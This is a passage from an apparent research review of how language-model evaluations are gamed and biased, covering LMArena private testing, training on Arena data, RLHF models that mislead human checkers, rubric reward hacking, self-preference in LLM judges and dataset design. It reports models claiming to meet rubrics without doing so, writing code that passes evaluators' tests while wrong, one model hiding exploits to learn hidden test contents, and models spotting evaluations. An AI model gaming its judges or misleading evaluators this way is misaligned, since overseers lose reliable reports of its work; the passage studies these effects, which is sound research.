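LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a gain of the same order of magnitude. With $n$ votes between evenly matched models and no ties, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants would then gain about 14 points.

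LMArena's criticism of the larger figures is also fair. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are assumed to vary, and LMArena objects that the chosen spread had nothing to do with Arena. The researchers did test one real pair, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that both looked strong on internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, but their intervals overlap, and a single pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

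LMArena's point about the identical copies is weaker. Their confidence intervals did overlap, as LMArena says, so the difference in their scores was within ordinary noise. But a developer who always publishes the higher of two noisy scores will still overstate its model's performance on average.

The main disagreement is about the gain in win rate that remains after noise is removed. LMArena argues that any substantial boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This holds if "better" means closer to what Arena's voters prefer. But when Meta submitted a model tuned to those preferences, LMArena thought it needed a clearer label.

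LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. This addresses luck but not anticipation, since the fresh votes come from the same kind of voter. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. A limit would reduce the effects of both luck and anticipation, and full publication would let readers compare the winner with the other variants.

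### Training on the leaderboard's data

Companies with models on Arena also receive many of its users' prompts. To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as an independent measure.

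| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points and the MMLU score fell by 0.6. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Some of the gain may be overfitting, because 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. But if the training data overlapped with ArenaHard to a similar degree, repeats could account for at most nine of the 26 points, even if the model won every repeated prompt that it would otherwise have lost.

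The rest could be anticipation or a real improvement in answering the kinds of questions people ask on Arena. MMLU scores can't distinguish between the two, because a model may learn to write much better explanations without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. A more informative experiment would replace the Arena data with an equal amount of good chat data from elsewhere, then have several unrelated judges compare the models on new prompts. If the Arena-trained model won only under judges with tastes similar to those of Arena's voters, its advantage would be anticipation.

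LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters and so can't support claims about Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation across existing models needn't hold for a model deliberately trained on Arena data.

### Misled evaluators and simulated audiences

For tasks with known answers, researchers can measure whether a judge's approval tracks correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether models' answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

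In this result, the trained model anticipated a misplaced standard. The people relying on the evaluators wanted correct answers, but the evaluators approved answers that looked correct after a few minutes of checking. Giving evaluators more time would show how much of the problem came from haste. More time might not be enough on the programming problems, because the trained model sometimes wrote partly incorrect programs that passed all of the evaluators' own tests.

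In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social-media users rather than individual evaluators. Sales rose 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation, and social-media engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation.

The first number in each pair is the target score and the second is an independent measure of harm, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The training makes anticipation likely, but the figures alone don't show that the false claims won the sales or the votes. Longer or livelier pitches might have won them, with the false claims as a side effect. One could test this by removing the false claims from winning pitches and showing the edited pitches to the same audience. If the advantage disappeared, the audience had been rewarding deception.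 Repeating the experiment with real customers would also help, because their standards may differ from those of simulated ones.

### Credit for claiming to be correct

Requests for health advice or scientific explanations often have no single right answer, so developers sometimes train models against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a language-model judge checks one by one. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way can learn to claim to have met the criteria instead of meeting them.

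They prepared small "student" models in two ways, each using a larger "teacher" model that was given the rubric. Some students learned to copy the teacher's finished answers. Others generated their own answers without the rubric and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both groups then went through reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B scoring their answers against the rubric.

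After 600 steps of this training on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the copying student's answers as claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the other student's. One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The copying student wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The other student supplied actual formulas and received 0.648 out of 1.

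Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and to give no credit for claims alone:

| How the student learned from the teacher | Score before regrading | Score after regrading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied finished answers | 0.830 | 0.404 | 0.426 |
| Matched next-word probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.005 |
| Copied finished answers from a teacher not told to maximise its score | 0.677 | 0.362 | 0.315 |

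The last row comes from a separate run in which the student learned a different shortcut. It wrote outlines telling the reader what to discuss, and the judge often gave credit as if the discussion were there. One outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, listed a quantitative example and a final answer as things to include and received all 30 points.

Both gradings cover the same answers, so luck and overfitting to particular questions can't explain these gaps. Training had moved the student's answers toward something the judge wrongly rewarded. The rubric required real content, so the fault lay in how the judge applied it. Qwen3-32B could apply it more strictly when told what to look for. Its second reading alone lowered the copying student's score from 0.830 to 0.422, and an automatic check of its quotations lowered the score by only another 0.018. Because only the flagged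 answers were regraded, the regrading may still have missed shortcuts that the keyword search didn't cover.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the student copied some claims of compliance from the teacher's answers, which were written to maximise the rubric score, and that reinforcement learning then amplified these claims. In the separate run, another shortcut appeared without the instruction to maximise the score, which suggests that the instruction wasn't the only cause. Access to the rubric doesn't inevitably lead to empty claims, because the teacher saw it in both methods. These students learned their shortcuts through ordinary training, though people can also deliberately attack automatic judges to get high scores for poor answers.

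The target score also became less useful for training. On 41.2% of the prompts, all eight answers sampled from the copying student received full marks, so the rubric score could not be used to rank them.

Training against the rubric also produced real gains. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers to held-out science questions and gave no credit for bare claims. Under this judge, the larger of two students that learned from next-word probabilities improved from 0.705 to 0.829 after reinforcement learning. Even the copying student of the same size improved from 0.682 to 0.815, though these scores may come from a different point in training than the regraded ones. A model can therefore get better at a task and at exploiting its judge in the same training run.

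### Covering the rubric with longer answers

GPT-4o-mini used the same rubrics as the training judge, so its scores can't show what the rubrics left out. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in *Eat Your Precision*. Around 90% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used training collection, require something to be present in the answer, and fewer than 9% require something to be absent. A model trained on them can raise its score by adding material and loses little if the material is unnecessary or wrong.

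They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, first with a standard reward for covering the rubric and then with a reward of their own called FORK. FORK divides an answer into units of about one sentence and calculates the share $P$ that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines this with the rubric coverage $R$ in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Covering more of the rubric (a higher $R$) can't make up for a very low $P$. An answer with $R = 0.36$ and $P = 0.26$ scores 0.30, while one with $R = 0.33$ and $P = 0.53$ scores 0.41.

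A model that took no part in the training, GPT-5.4, measured the results. It also compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model without seeing the rubric:

| Model | Rubric coverage | Necessary and correct units | Length relative to original | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Trained on coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
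| Trained with FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

With the standard reward, coverage rose by 13.1 points, yet the trained model lost almost every comparison with the model it started from. GPT-5.4 confirmed the gain, so the answers did contain more of what the rubric asked for, and the training judge hadn't simply mistaken claims for content. The rubric was a poor standard because it left out most of what makes extra material harmful. Overfitting to the training questions probably doesn't explain the result, since all these figures come from a test set. The pattern also recurred on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where coverage rose from 13.4% to 25.9% but the win rate was 7.1%.

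Ryu and colleagues tried to repair the rubric by adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. The win rate was still only 4.3%, perhaps because two criteria carry too little weight among many others that reward additions.

With FORK, the target and independent scores rose together. On HealthBench, coverage reached 25.2%, almost as high as with the standard reward, and the win rate was 74.1%. The benefit was smaller on science questions, where the standard reward had done less damage. On those questions, the standard reward had a win rate of 38.6%, compared with 61.5% for a version of FORK that gave coverage more weight.

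GPT-5.4's preferences also depend on the instructions it is given. When Ryu and colleagues changed them, FORK's win rate on the medical test set rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the win rate of a FORK variant that used criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't repeat this check for the standard reward because its win rates were already so low, but given the variant's 68-point rise, the standard reward's 3.1% may depend heavily on the original instructions.

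Some of FORK's success may also come from anticipation. It rewards correctness and the removal of unnecessary text, and GPT-5.4 scored correctness and conciseness, among other qualities, when it compared the answers. To find out how much patients would gain, clinicians could rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, recording errors and omissions separately from their overall preference.

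## Measuring a judge's bias with the candidates held fixed

The experiments on anticipation changed the candidates and recorded how the win rate changed. To measure a judge's bias, researchers can instead hold the candidates fixed and change the judge, or change what the judge knows about who wrote them. Most of this work concerns self-preference in language-model judges. A reward model writes no answers and so can't prefer its own, though it can overrate a particular generator's answers. The arbitration studies could express bias as a weight α on a measured distance. Nobody can measure that distance directly for text, so researchers look for comparisons in which it should cancel out.

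### What a judge's votes for itself contain

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series, answer 620 medical questions from practising U.S. physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown without names and in random order.

As a judge, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. The panel as a whole also ranked Opus's answers first and Qwen's last, so these shares alone don't show that Opus is extremely biased toward its own answers or that Qwen is biased against its own.

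We can write the log-odds that a judge picks its own model's answer as a sum of three terms:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{own answer wins})}{P(\text{rival's answer wins})} = q + t + b.$$

Only $b$ is source bias here. The term $q$ is how much better the judge's own answer is by the standard of the people relying on the judge. The term $t$ is the extra advantage that answer gets from being close to this judge's standard, which arises because the same model wrote the answer and judged it. For example, a model that learned to open with a recommendation will write answers that way and probably reward them too.

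*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns against mistaking $q$ for bias. The term $t$ is easier to overlook, because removing $q$ entirely still leaves $t$ and $b$ mixed together.

### Subtracting a reference judgment of quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimate quality with a reference panel and subtract it. Three models unrelated to those under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) vote on each pair of answers, and the majority vote serves as the "gold" judgment. The *DBG score* is the win rate that judge A gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives them:

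$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

The quality gap $\delta$ corresponds to $q$ above. The bias $b_A$ is everything else that pushes judge A toward its own answer, so it includes both $t$ and $b$.

Subtracting the panel's preference rate from each judge's can reverse which judge appears more biased toward its own answers. On 500 general requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred its own 50.0% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time and Llama's 45.5%, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5.

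The score depends on the panel being right. Human annotators agreed with it on 74% of a sample covering three pairs of models, and their win rates for each pair were within three points of the panel's. That is reassuring for large scores but not for small ones like Qwen's.

The score also depends on the quality gap, so two judges with the same bias can get very different scores. A bias of 0.85 in log-odds adds 20 points to the win rate when the two answers are equally good, but less than 3 points when the judge's own answer would already win 95% of the time.

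A more serious problem is that a poor judge can get a high score without favouring either answer. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answer half the time. If the panel preferred that answer in only 8% of cases, the DBG score would be 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, scored 41.7 when paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1. The gap may arise because the small model was hardly assessing quality at all, although Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models assess it more fairly.

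### Comparing errors about oneself with errors about others

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation, partly on the answers that Chen and colleagues had released. They look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong or worse than a reference answer. Let $s_J(x, o_J, o_R)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for its own inferior answer $o_J$ over the reference answer $o_R$. They then replace $o_J$ with an answer $o_K$ from another model that also lost to $o_R$, and average the difference:

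$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\big].$$

They call this comparison the *Evaluator Quality Baseline*. A judge that merely guesses gives both inferior answers the same chance, so $\Delta$ is zero. The table shows how varied the results were (the middle column follows from the other two):

| Judge and task | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for others' inferior answers | Difference (points) |
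|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model chose effectively at random. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded the baseline, and the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

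GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries much less than other models' inferior summaries. This is surprising because the summarisation task comes from a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. But the comparison matches summaries only on whether they lost to the reference, not on how badly they lost. The other summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even where they lost.

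The 10.4% figure is also an average over very different judges. Qwen2.5-32B kept more than half of its measured self-preference on general requests, and larger models tended to keep more than smaller ones. Most of the judges were small or are now old, so the figure may be too low for the models people use as judges in 2026.

What remains after this correction need not be source bias. Suppose a judge wrongly answers C to a multiple-choice question, and the same error makes it vote for C whichever model gave that answer. Another model that wrongly answered B gets no such advantage, so $\Delta$ is positive even though the source doesn't affect the judge's vote.

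Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only replacement answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own answer. Averaged over mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, the difference rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B and fell from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. Shared mistakes therefore don't explain the whole difference, but the judge may still find its own style of reasoning more convincing.

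### Comparing judges on the same answer

Ansari and colleagues keep the answer and change the judge. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best, and $J$ is the number of judges, then the *Answer Rank Bias* is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j.$$

The bias is positive when a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. It averaged 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The judges also scored the answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. On a subset of questions judged without those criteria, the average bias was similar (1.26).

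With eight candidates, moving up one position means beating one more of seven rivals, so we can convert these ranks into approximate win rates:

| Model | Win rate under its own judging | Win rate under the other seven judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 0.97 |
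| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 0.32 |

Opus would keep most of its 99.4% with a different judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers win nine in ten comparisons when Sol is the judge, but the other judges rate them as average.

Comparing ranks is safer than comparing scores, because some judges are stricter than others. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

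Guessing could explain some of the effect here too. A judge that ranks at random puts every answer at 4.5 on average. The other judges put Qwen 3.5 122B's answers at about 6.6, so if Qwen ranked at random on a third of the questions, it would show a bias of roughly 0.7 without favouring itself. Guessing is most plausible for the Qwen models, which Ansari and colleagues treat as clear cases of self-preference among weak generators. Guessing can't explain the GPT results. The other judges put Sol's answers at about 4.7, so random ranking could add at most 0.2 positions to Sol's bias, and it would have made Terra's bias negative.

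The measure also slightly exaggerates the bias, because ranks are zero-sum. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other answers down, so each model's answers rank slightly lower under every rival judge. If the judges would otherwise agree, a measured gap of 1.22 means that the average judge moved its own answer up by about 1.07 positions.

A second experiment, with simulated consultations, shows why win rate should be distinguished from bias. The judges ranked the same 200 sets of conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate when it was the judge fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its Answer Rank Bias only fell from 0.62 to 0.41. The average Answer Rank Bias over all judges stayed between 0.53 and 0.62.

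These results come only from models because physicians have not finished rating the answers. Sol's ratings of its own answers could therefore be right and the other seven judges' ratings wrong. Holding an answer fixed removes its quality from the comparison only if all judges assess that quality equally accurately.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging with the generator's name on every answer. The average bias fell by 0.094 positions, from 1.24 to 1.15 (95% interval for the change: −0.148 to −0.040). Hiding the names therefore does almost nothing to reduce self-preference.

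Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that labels clearly affected the judges' scores. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a story. The same models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

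Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher scores. But after accounting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, the average advantage was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. When the analysis included all ten judges and allowed the effect to vary between them, the average was 0.18 and its interval still included zero. The effect varied a lot between judges (standard deviation 0.41), so individual judges may still have favored or penalized their own selections.

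Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The true source made almost no difference, which was expected because they had chosen pairs with similar scores.

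Compared with their scores for unlabeled selections, six of the ten judges scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for selections labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections labeled as not its own. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility.

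The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they gave the judges different information. A judge that sees the label "GPT-5.6 Sol" can tell that the answer is its own only if it knows its own name, whereas "your own selection" is explicit. Names also carry reputations that can affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores across three judges from different companies. If the name Opus raises scores from every judge, Opus's answers rise in all the rankings, and Answer Rank Bias stays the same or falls.

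The studies also used different scales of judgment. A shift of 0.43 points is easy to see in single scores for selections of equal quality, but it may change few places in a ranking of eight answers with clear differences between them. Researchers could settle this by adding the "own" and "other" labels to the medical answers and leaving the rest of that study unchanged.

### Shared taste or recognition

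Self-preference persists when names are hidden, which Ansari and colleagues take as a sign that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning and don't identify the author. The result shows that judges don't need names to favour their own text, but it doesn't rule out recognition. A judge that favours text it recognises as its own would also produce the same rankings with the names hidden.

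If a judge prefers a certain style no matter who writes it, and its own answer has that style, then its answer is well positioned and its self-preference isn't source bias.

Several results fit both explanations. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite all answers in a more attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations also reduced their scores, from 10.5 to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. Both changes remove the style that the judge may favour as well as the clues it could use to recognise its own text.

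The story selections also had no style, and self-preference disappeared on average. Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the taste explanation. Each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the selecting model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a judge that likes the familiar should have preferred its own selections. That argument works only if the taste extends to story elements, and a judge may like its own phrasing without preferring its own plot choices.

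Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to separating the explanations. They use predictability, a common measure of familiarity, and compare a judge's own outputs with others that are about equally predictable to it. For the most predictable outputs, judges still had a self-preference score of 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. They also asked judges which outputs were their own. On coding tasks, the score was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own, and lower for its own outputs that it didn't recognise.

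This is the best evidence here for recognition, but the outputs that a judge recognises are probably also the most typical of its style. Recognition also can't be the general explanation if models are bad at it, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test in which ten models showed no consistent ability to recognise their own text.

The medical study contains a further clue. Judges from the same family ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that this average can't isolate the preference for a sibling model because it includes each model's judgment of itself. But together with the 1.22 for exact models, it can. Let $a$ be how far a judge raises its own answer compared with judges from other families, and $s$ how far it raises its sibling's. If both judges in a family count equally,

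$$a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{a + s}{2} = 1.27,$$

which gives $a \approx 1.4$ and $s \approx 1.2$. Judges raised a sibling's answers almost as much as their own. This suggests a taste that the two models acquired through similar training, although a judge might also mistake a sibling's text for its own. The estimate has no confidence interval and comes from only four families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which judges never score their own model's outputs, so that any favour must be at the level of the family.

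The most useful test would be one for which the two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the anonymous comparison | If the judge likes its own style | If the judge favours text it recognises as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite all answers in one style | advantage shrinks | advantage shrinks |
| Have an unrelated model imitate the judge's style | imitation gains | imitation gains if it fools the judge |
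| Include an answer from a sibling model | sibling gains | sibling gains only if mistaken for the judge |
| Say that all answers come from other models | advantage remains | advantage disappears if the judge believes it |

The last of these separates them best. Suppose Sol were told that none of the answers was its own. If it still ranked its own medical answers almost three positions higher than the other judges do, recognition would be an unlikely cause. Sol might still attribute some answers to itself despite the statement, so the researchers would have to ask it afterwards which ones it had written.

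Chae and colleagues told judges that the judges' own selections came from another model, but only for pairs the judges had already scored equally, so there was no advantage to remove. Their experiment shows that judges favour work they are told is their own, but not whether judges conclude that work is their own when nobody tells them.

### Correcting judges without knowing the cause

Some researchers try to reduce the bias without explaining it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, start from Elo ratings, which chess players use. After each comparison, a model's rating $R_i$ changes in proportion to how surprising the result was. UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) makes this update

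$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K_{ij}\,(s_i - \hat p_{ij}),$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that model $i$ beats model $j$. In ordinary Elo, $K$ is a constant and $s_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In UDA, a small neural network sets both for each comparison, so it can shrink or soften a verdict that looks biased. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer that the judge itself wrote. The network trains without human labels, by bringing the ratings of ten judges closer to their average.

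Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own models ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below its starting value. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. The judge's own answer seems to help the network identify which verdicts to discount.

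The uncorrected average of all ten judges correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, higher than the corrected judges' average correlation. Someone who can run ten judges on every comparison would do better to average them. UDA is more useful to someone who has trained the network on a panel and can run only one judge afterwards.

UDA also applies the same correction whether a judge favours answers like its own out of taste or because they are right. If they are right and the rest of the panel is wrong, UDA pulls the judge toward the panel's mistake. Zhang and colleagues accept that the most accurate judges may get slightly worse.

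A panel of language models cannot reveal a bias that all its members share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports a large shared preference among judges for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for the judge's own model. Such a shared preference would cancel out of Answer Rank Bias, affect the reference judgments behind the DBG score, and remain after UDA's averaging. Detecting it requires human judgments or answers whose correctness can be checked.

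## Designing preference datasets that separate the two

Researchers who test a judge on existing answers are limited to the differences already present in those answers. Someone building a new preference dataset can choose which generators write the candidates, what information about the judge to give them, and how much the two candidates in a pair differ. Each choice can rule out some explanations of a high win rate, but separating source bias from positioning requires all three.

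### Crossing generators with judges

In a crossed design, every judge scores candidates from every generator on the same prompts. Otherwise, a generator might get high scores just because its judges were lenient. *CyclicJudge* (2026) relies on this design. Since the same judges score every output, a judge's general leniency raises all outputs' scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) writes a score as a sum of effects for the generator, the prompt, the judge and each combination of these, plus noise. The effect that matters here is the *interaction* between generator and judge, which measures how much better a generator does under one judge than its general quality would predict. For the log-odds that generator $g$ beats a fixed reference answer under judge $j$, we can write

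$$\eta_{gj} = \mu + q_g + h_j + (b_{gj} + t_{gj}),$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $q_g$ is the generator's general quality and $h_j$ is how the judge regards the reference answers. The interaction is the part in brackets. It consists of source bias, $b_{gj}$, and the advantage from being close to this judge's standard, $t_{gj}$, which includes any anticipation.

Crossing generators with judges shows only the sum of judge bias and candidate positioning. If a generator does better under one judge than under another, either could be responsible, however many generators and judges the dataset includes.

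### Changing what the generator knows

To separate judge bias from candidate positioning, an experimenter can keep the generator and the judge fixed and vary only what the generator is told about the judge. The experimenter randomly assigns each prompt to one of three conditions. In the blind condition, the generator receives only the prompt. In the informed condition, it also receives a true description of the judge's preferences, and in the misinformed condition, a false description of the same length and detail. The judge isn't told the condition. Any bias towards the generator as a source should be about equal in all three conditions, so differences between them are due to positioning. This assumes that the description doesn't change the features by which the judge might recognise the generator.

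The misinformed condition controls for the possibility that any description of a judge could make a generator write longer or more careful answers. If informed candidates beat misinformed ones, the content of the description made the difference. Models may not believe a false description in a prompt, so the reward-seeking experiments instilled beliefs by fine-tuning.

Omitting the judge from the prompt does not guarantee that a generator is blind to it, because habits from earlier training remain and a capable model may find out how its work will be scored. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. A model may also guess from the prompt that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models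 whether transcripts came from evaluations or ordinary use. Given one of each, the models would rank the evaluation as more evaluation-like 76% to 89% of the time. The study did not measure whether models act on this difference.

### Splitting a 15-point difference

Suppose a generator answers the same prompts blind and again with a true description of judge A. Judges A and B both compare its answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and the generator wins at these rates:

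| | Blind | Informed about judge A |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 55% | 68% |
| Judge B | 53% | 54% |

The highest and lowest rates are 15 points apart. Information about A raises the win rate under B by one point. Since the generator knew nothing about B, that point is an estimate of general improvement. Under A, the same information raises the win rate by 13 points, so 12 points remain after subtracting the general improvement. These are the gain from positioning for A. The last two points are the difference between the judges' verdicts on the blind candidates:

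$$68 - 53 = \underbrace{(54-53)}_{1} + \underbrace{\big[(68-55)-(54-53)\big]}_{12} + \underbrace{(55-53)}_{2}.$$

A constant source bias can't explain the 12 points, because A judged the same generator in both conditions. The scale makes little difference here, since positioning accounts for 81% of the total in log-odds instead of 80%.

The remaining two points may reflect A's taste rather than source bias. If the generator has always written short paragraphs, and A likes short paragraphs more than B does, A will choose the generator's answers slightly more often in blind comparisons without favouring the source. A might also dislike the reference answers. Running a second, unrelated generator blind against the same references would test this, because A's dislike of the references should raise that generator's win rate too. Distinguishing taste from source bias requires pairs that are equally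 close to A's standard, and finding such pairs requires an estimate of that standard.

### What close pairs can and can't teach

When two candidates are nearly the same, the judge's choice reveals little about its standard. We can calculate how little. Suppose the candidates are at $L$ and $U$, with gap $g = U - L$ and midpoint $M$. The judge has a standard $a$ and compares squared distances with some random error, so that the log-odds of choosing the upper candidate are

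$$\ln\frac{P(\text{upper})}{P(\text{lower})} = k\big[(a-L)^2 - (U-a)^2\big] = 2kg\,(a - M),$$

where a larger $k$ means a more consistent judge. If the standard moves by one unit, the log-odds change by $2kg$. The *Fisher information*, which measures how much one comparison reveals about $a$, is the square of that slope multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the upper candidate wins:

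$$I(a) = 4k^2g^2\,p(1-p).$$

The variance of a good estimate from $n$ comparisons is about $1/(nI)$. When the standard is near the midpoint, $p(1-p)$ is about one quarter and $I$ is about $k^2g^2$. Halving the gap therefore leaves a quarter of the information, so the same precision takes about four times as many comparisons. With $k = 0.5$, estimating the standard with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 comparisons at a gap of 2, 400 at a gap of 1 and 10,000 at a gap of 0.2.

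If the standard isn't near the midpoint, widening the gap helps only up to a point. When the standard is one unit away, again with $k = 0.5$, the information per comparison rises from 0.20 at a gap of 1 to about 0.44 at a gap of 2.4. It then falls to 0.09 at a gap of 6, because the judge almost always picks the same candidate at that distance. A builder who doesn't know the standard should therefore use a range of gaps and midpoints.

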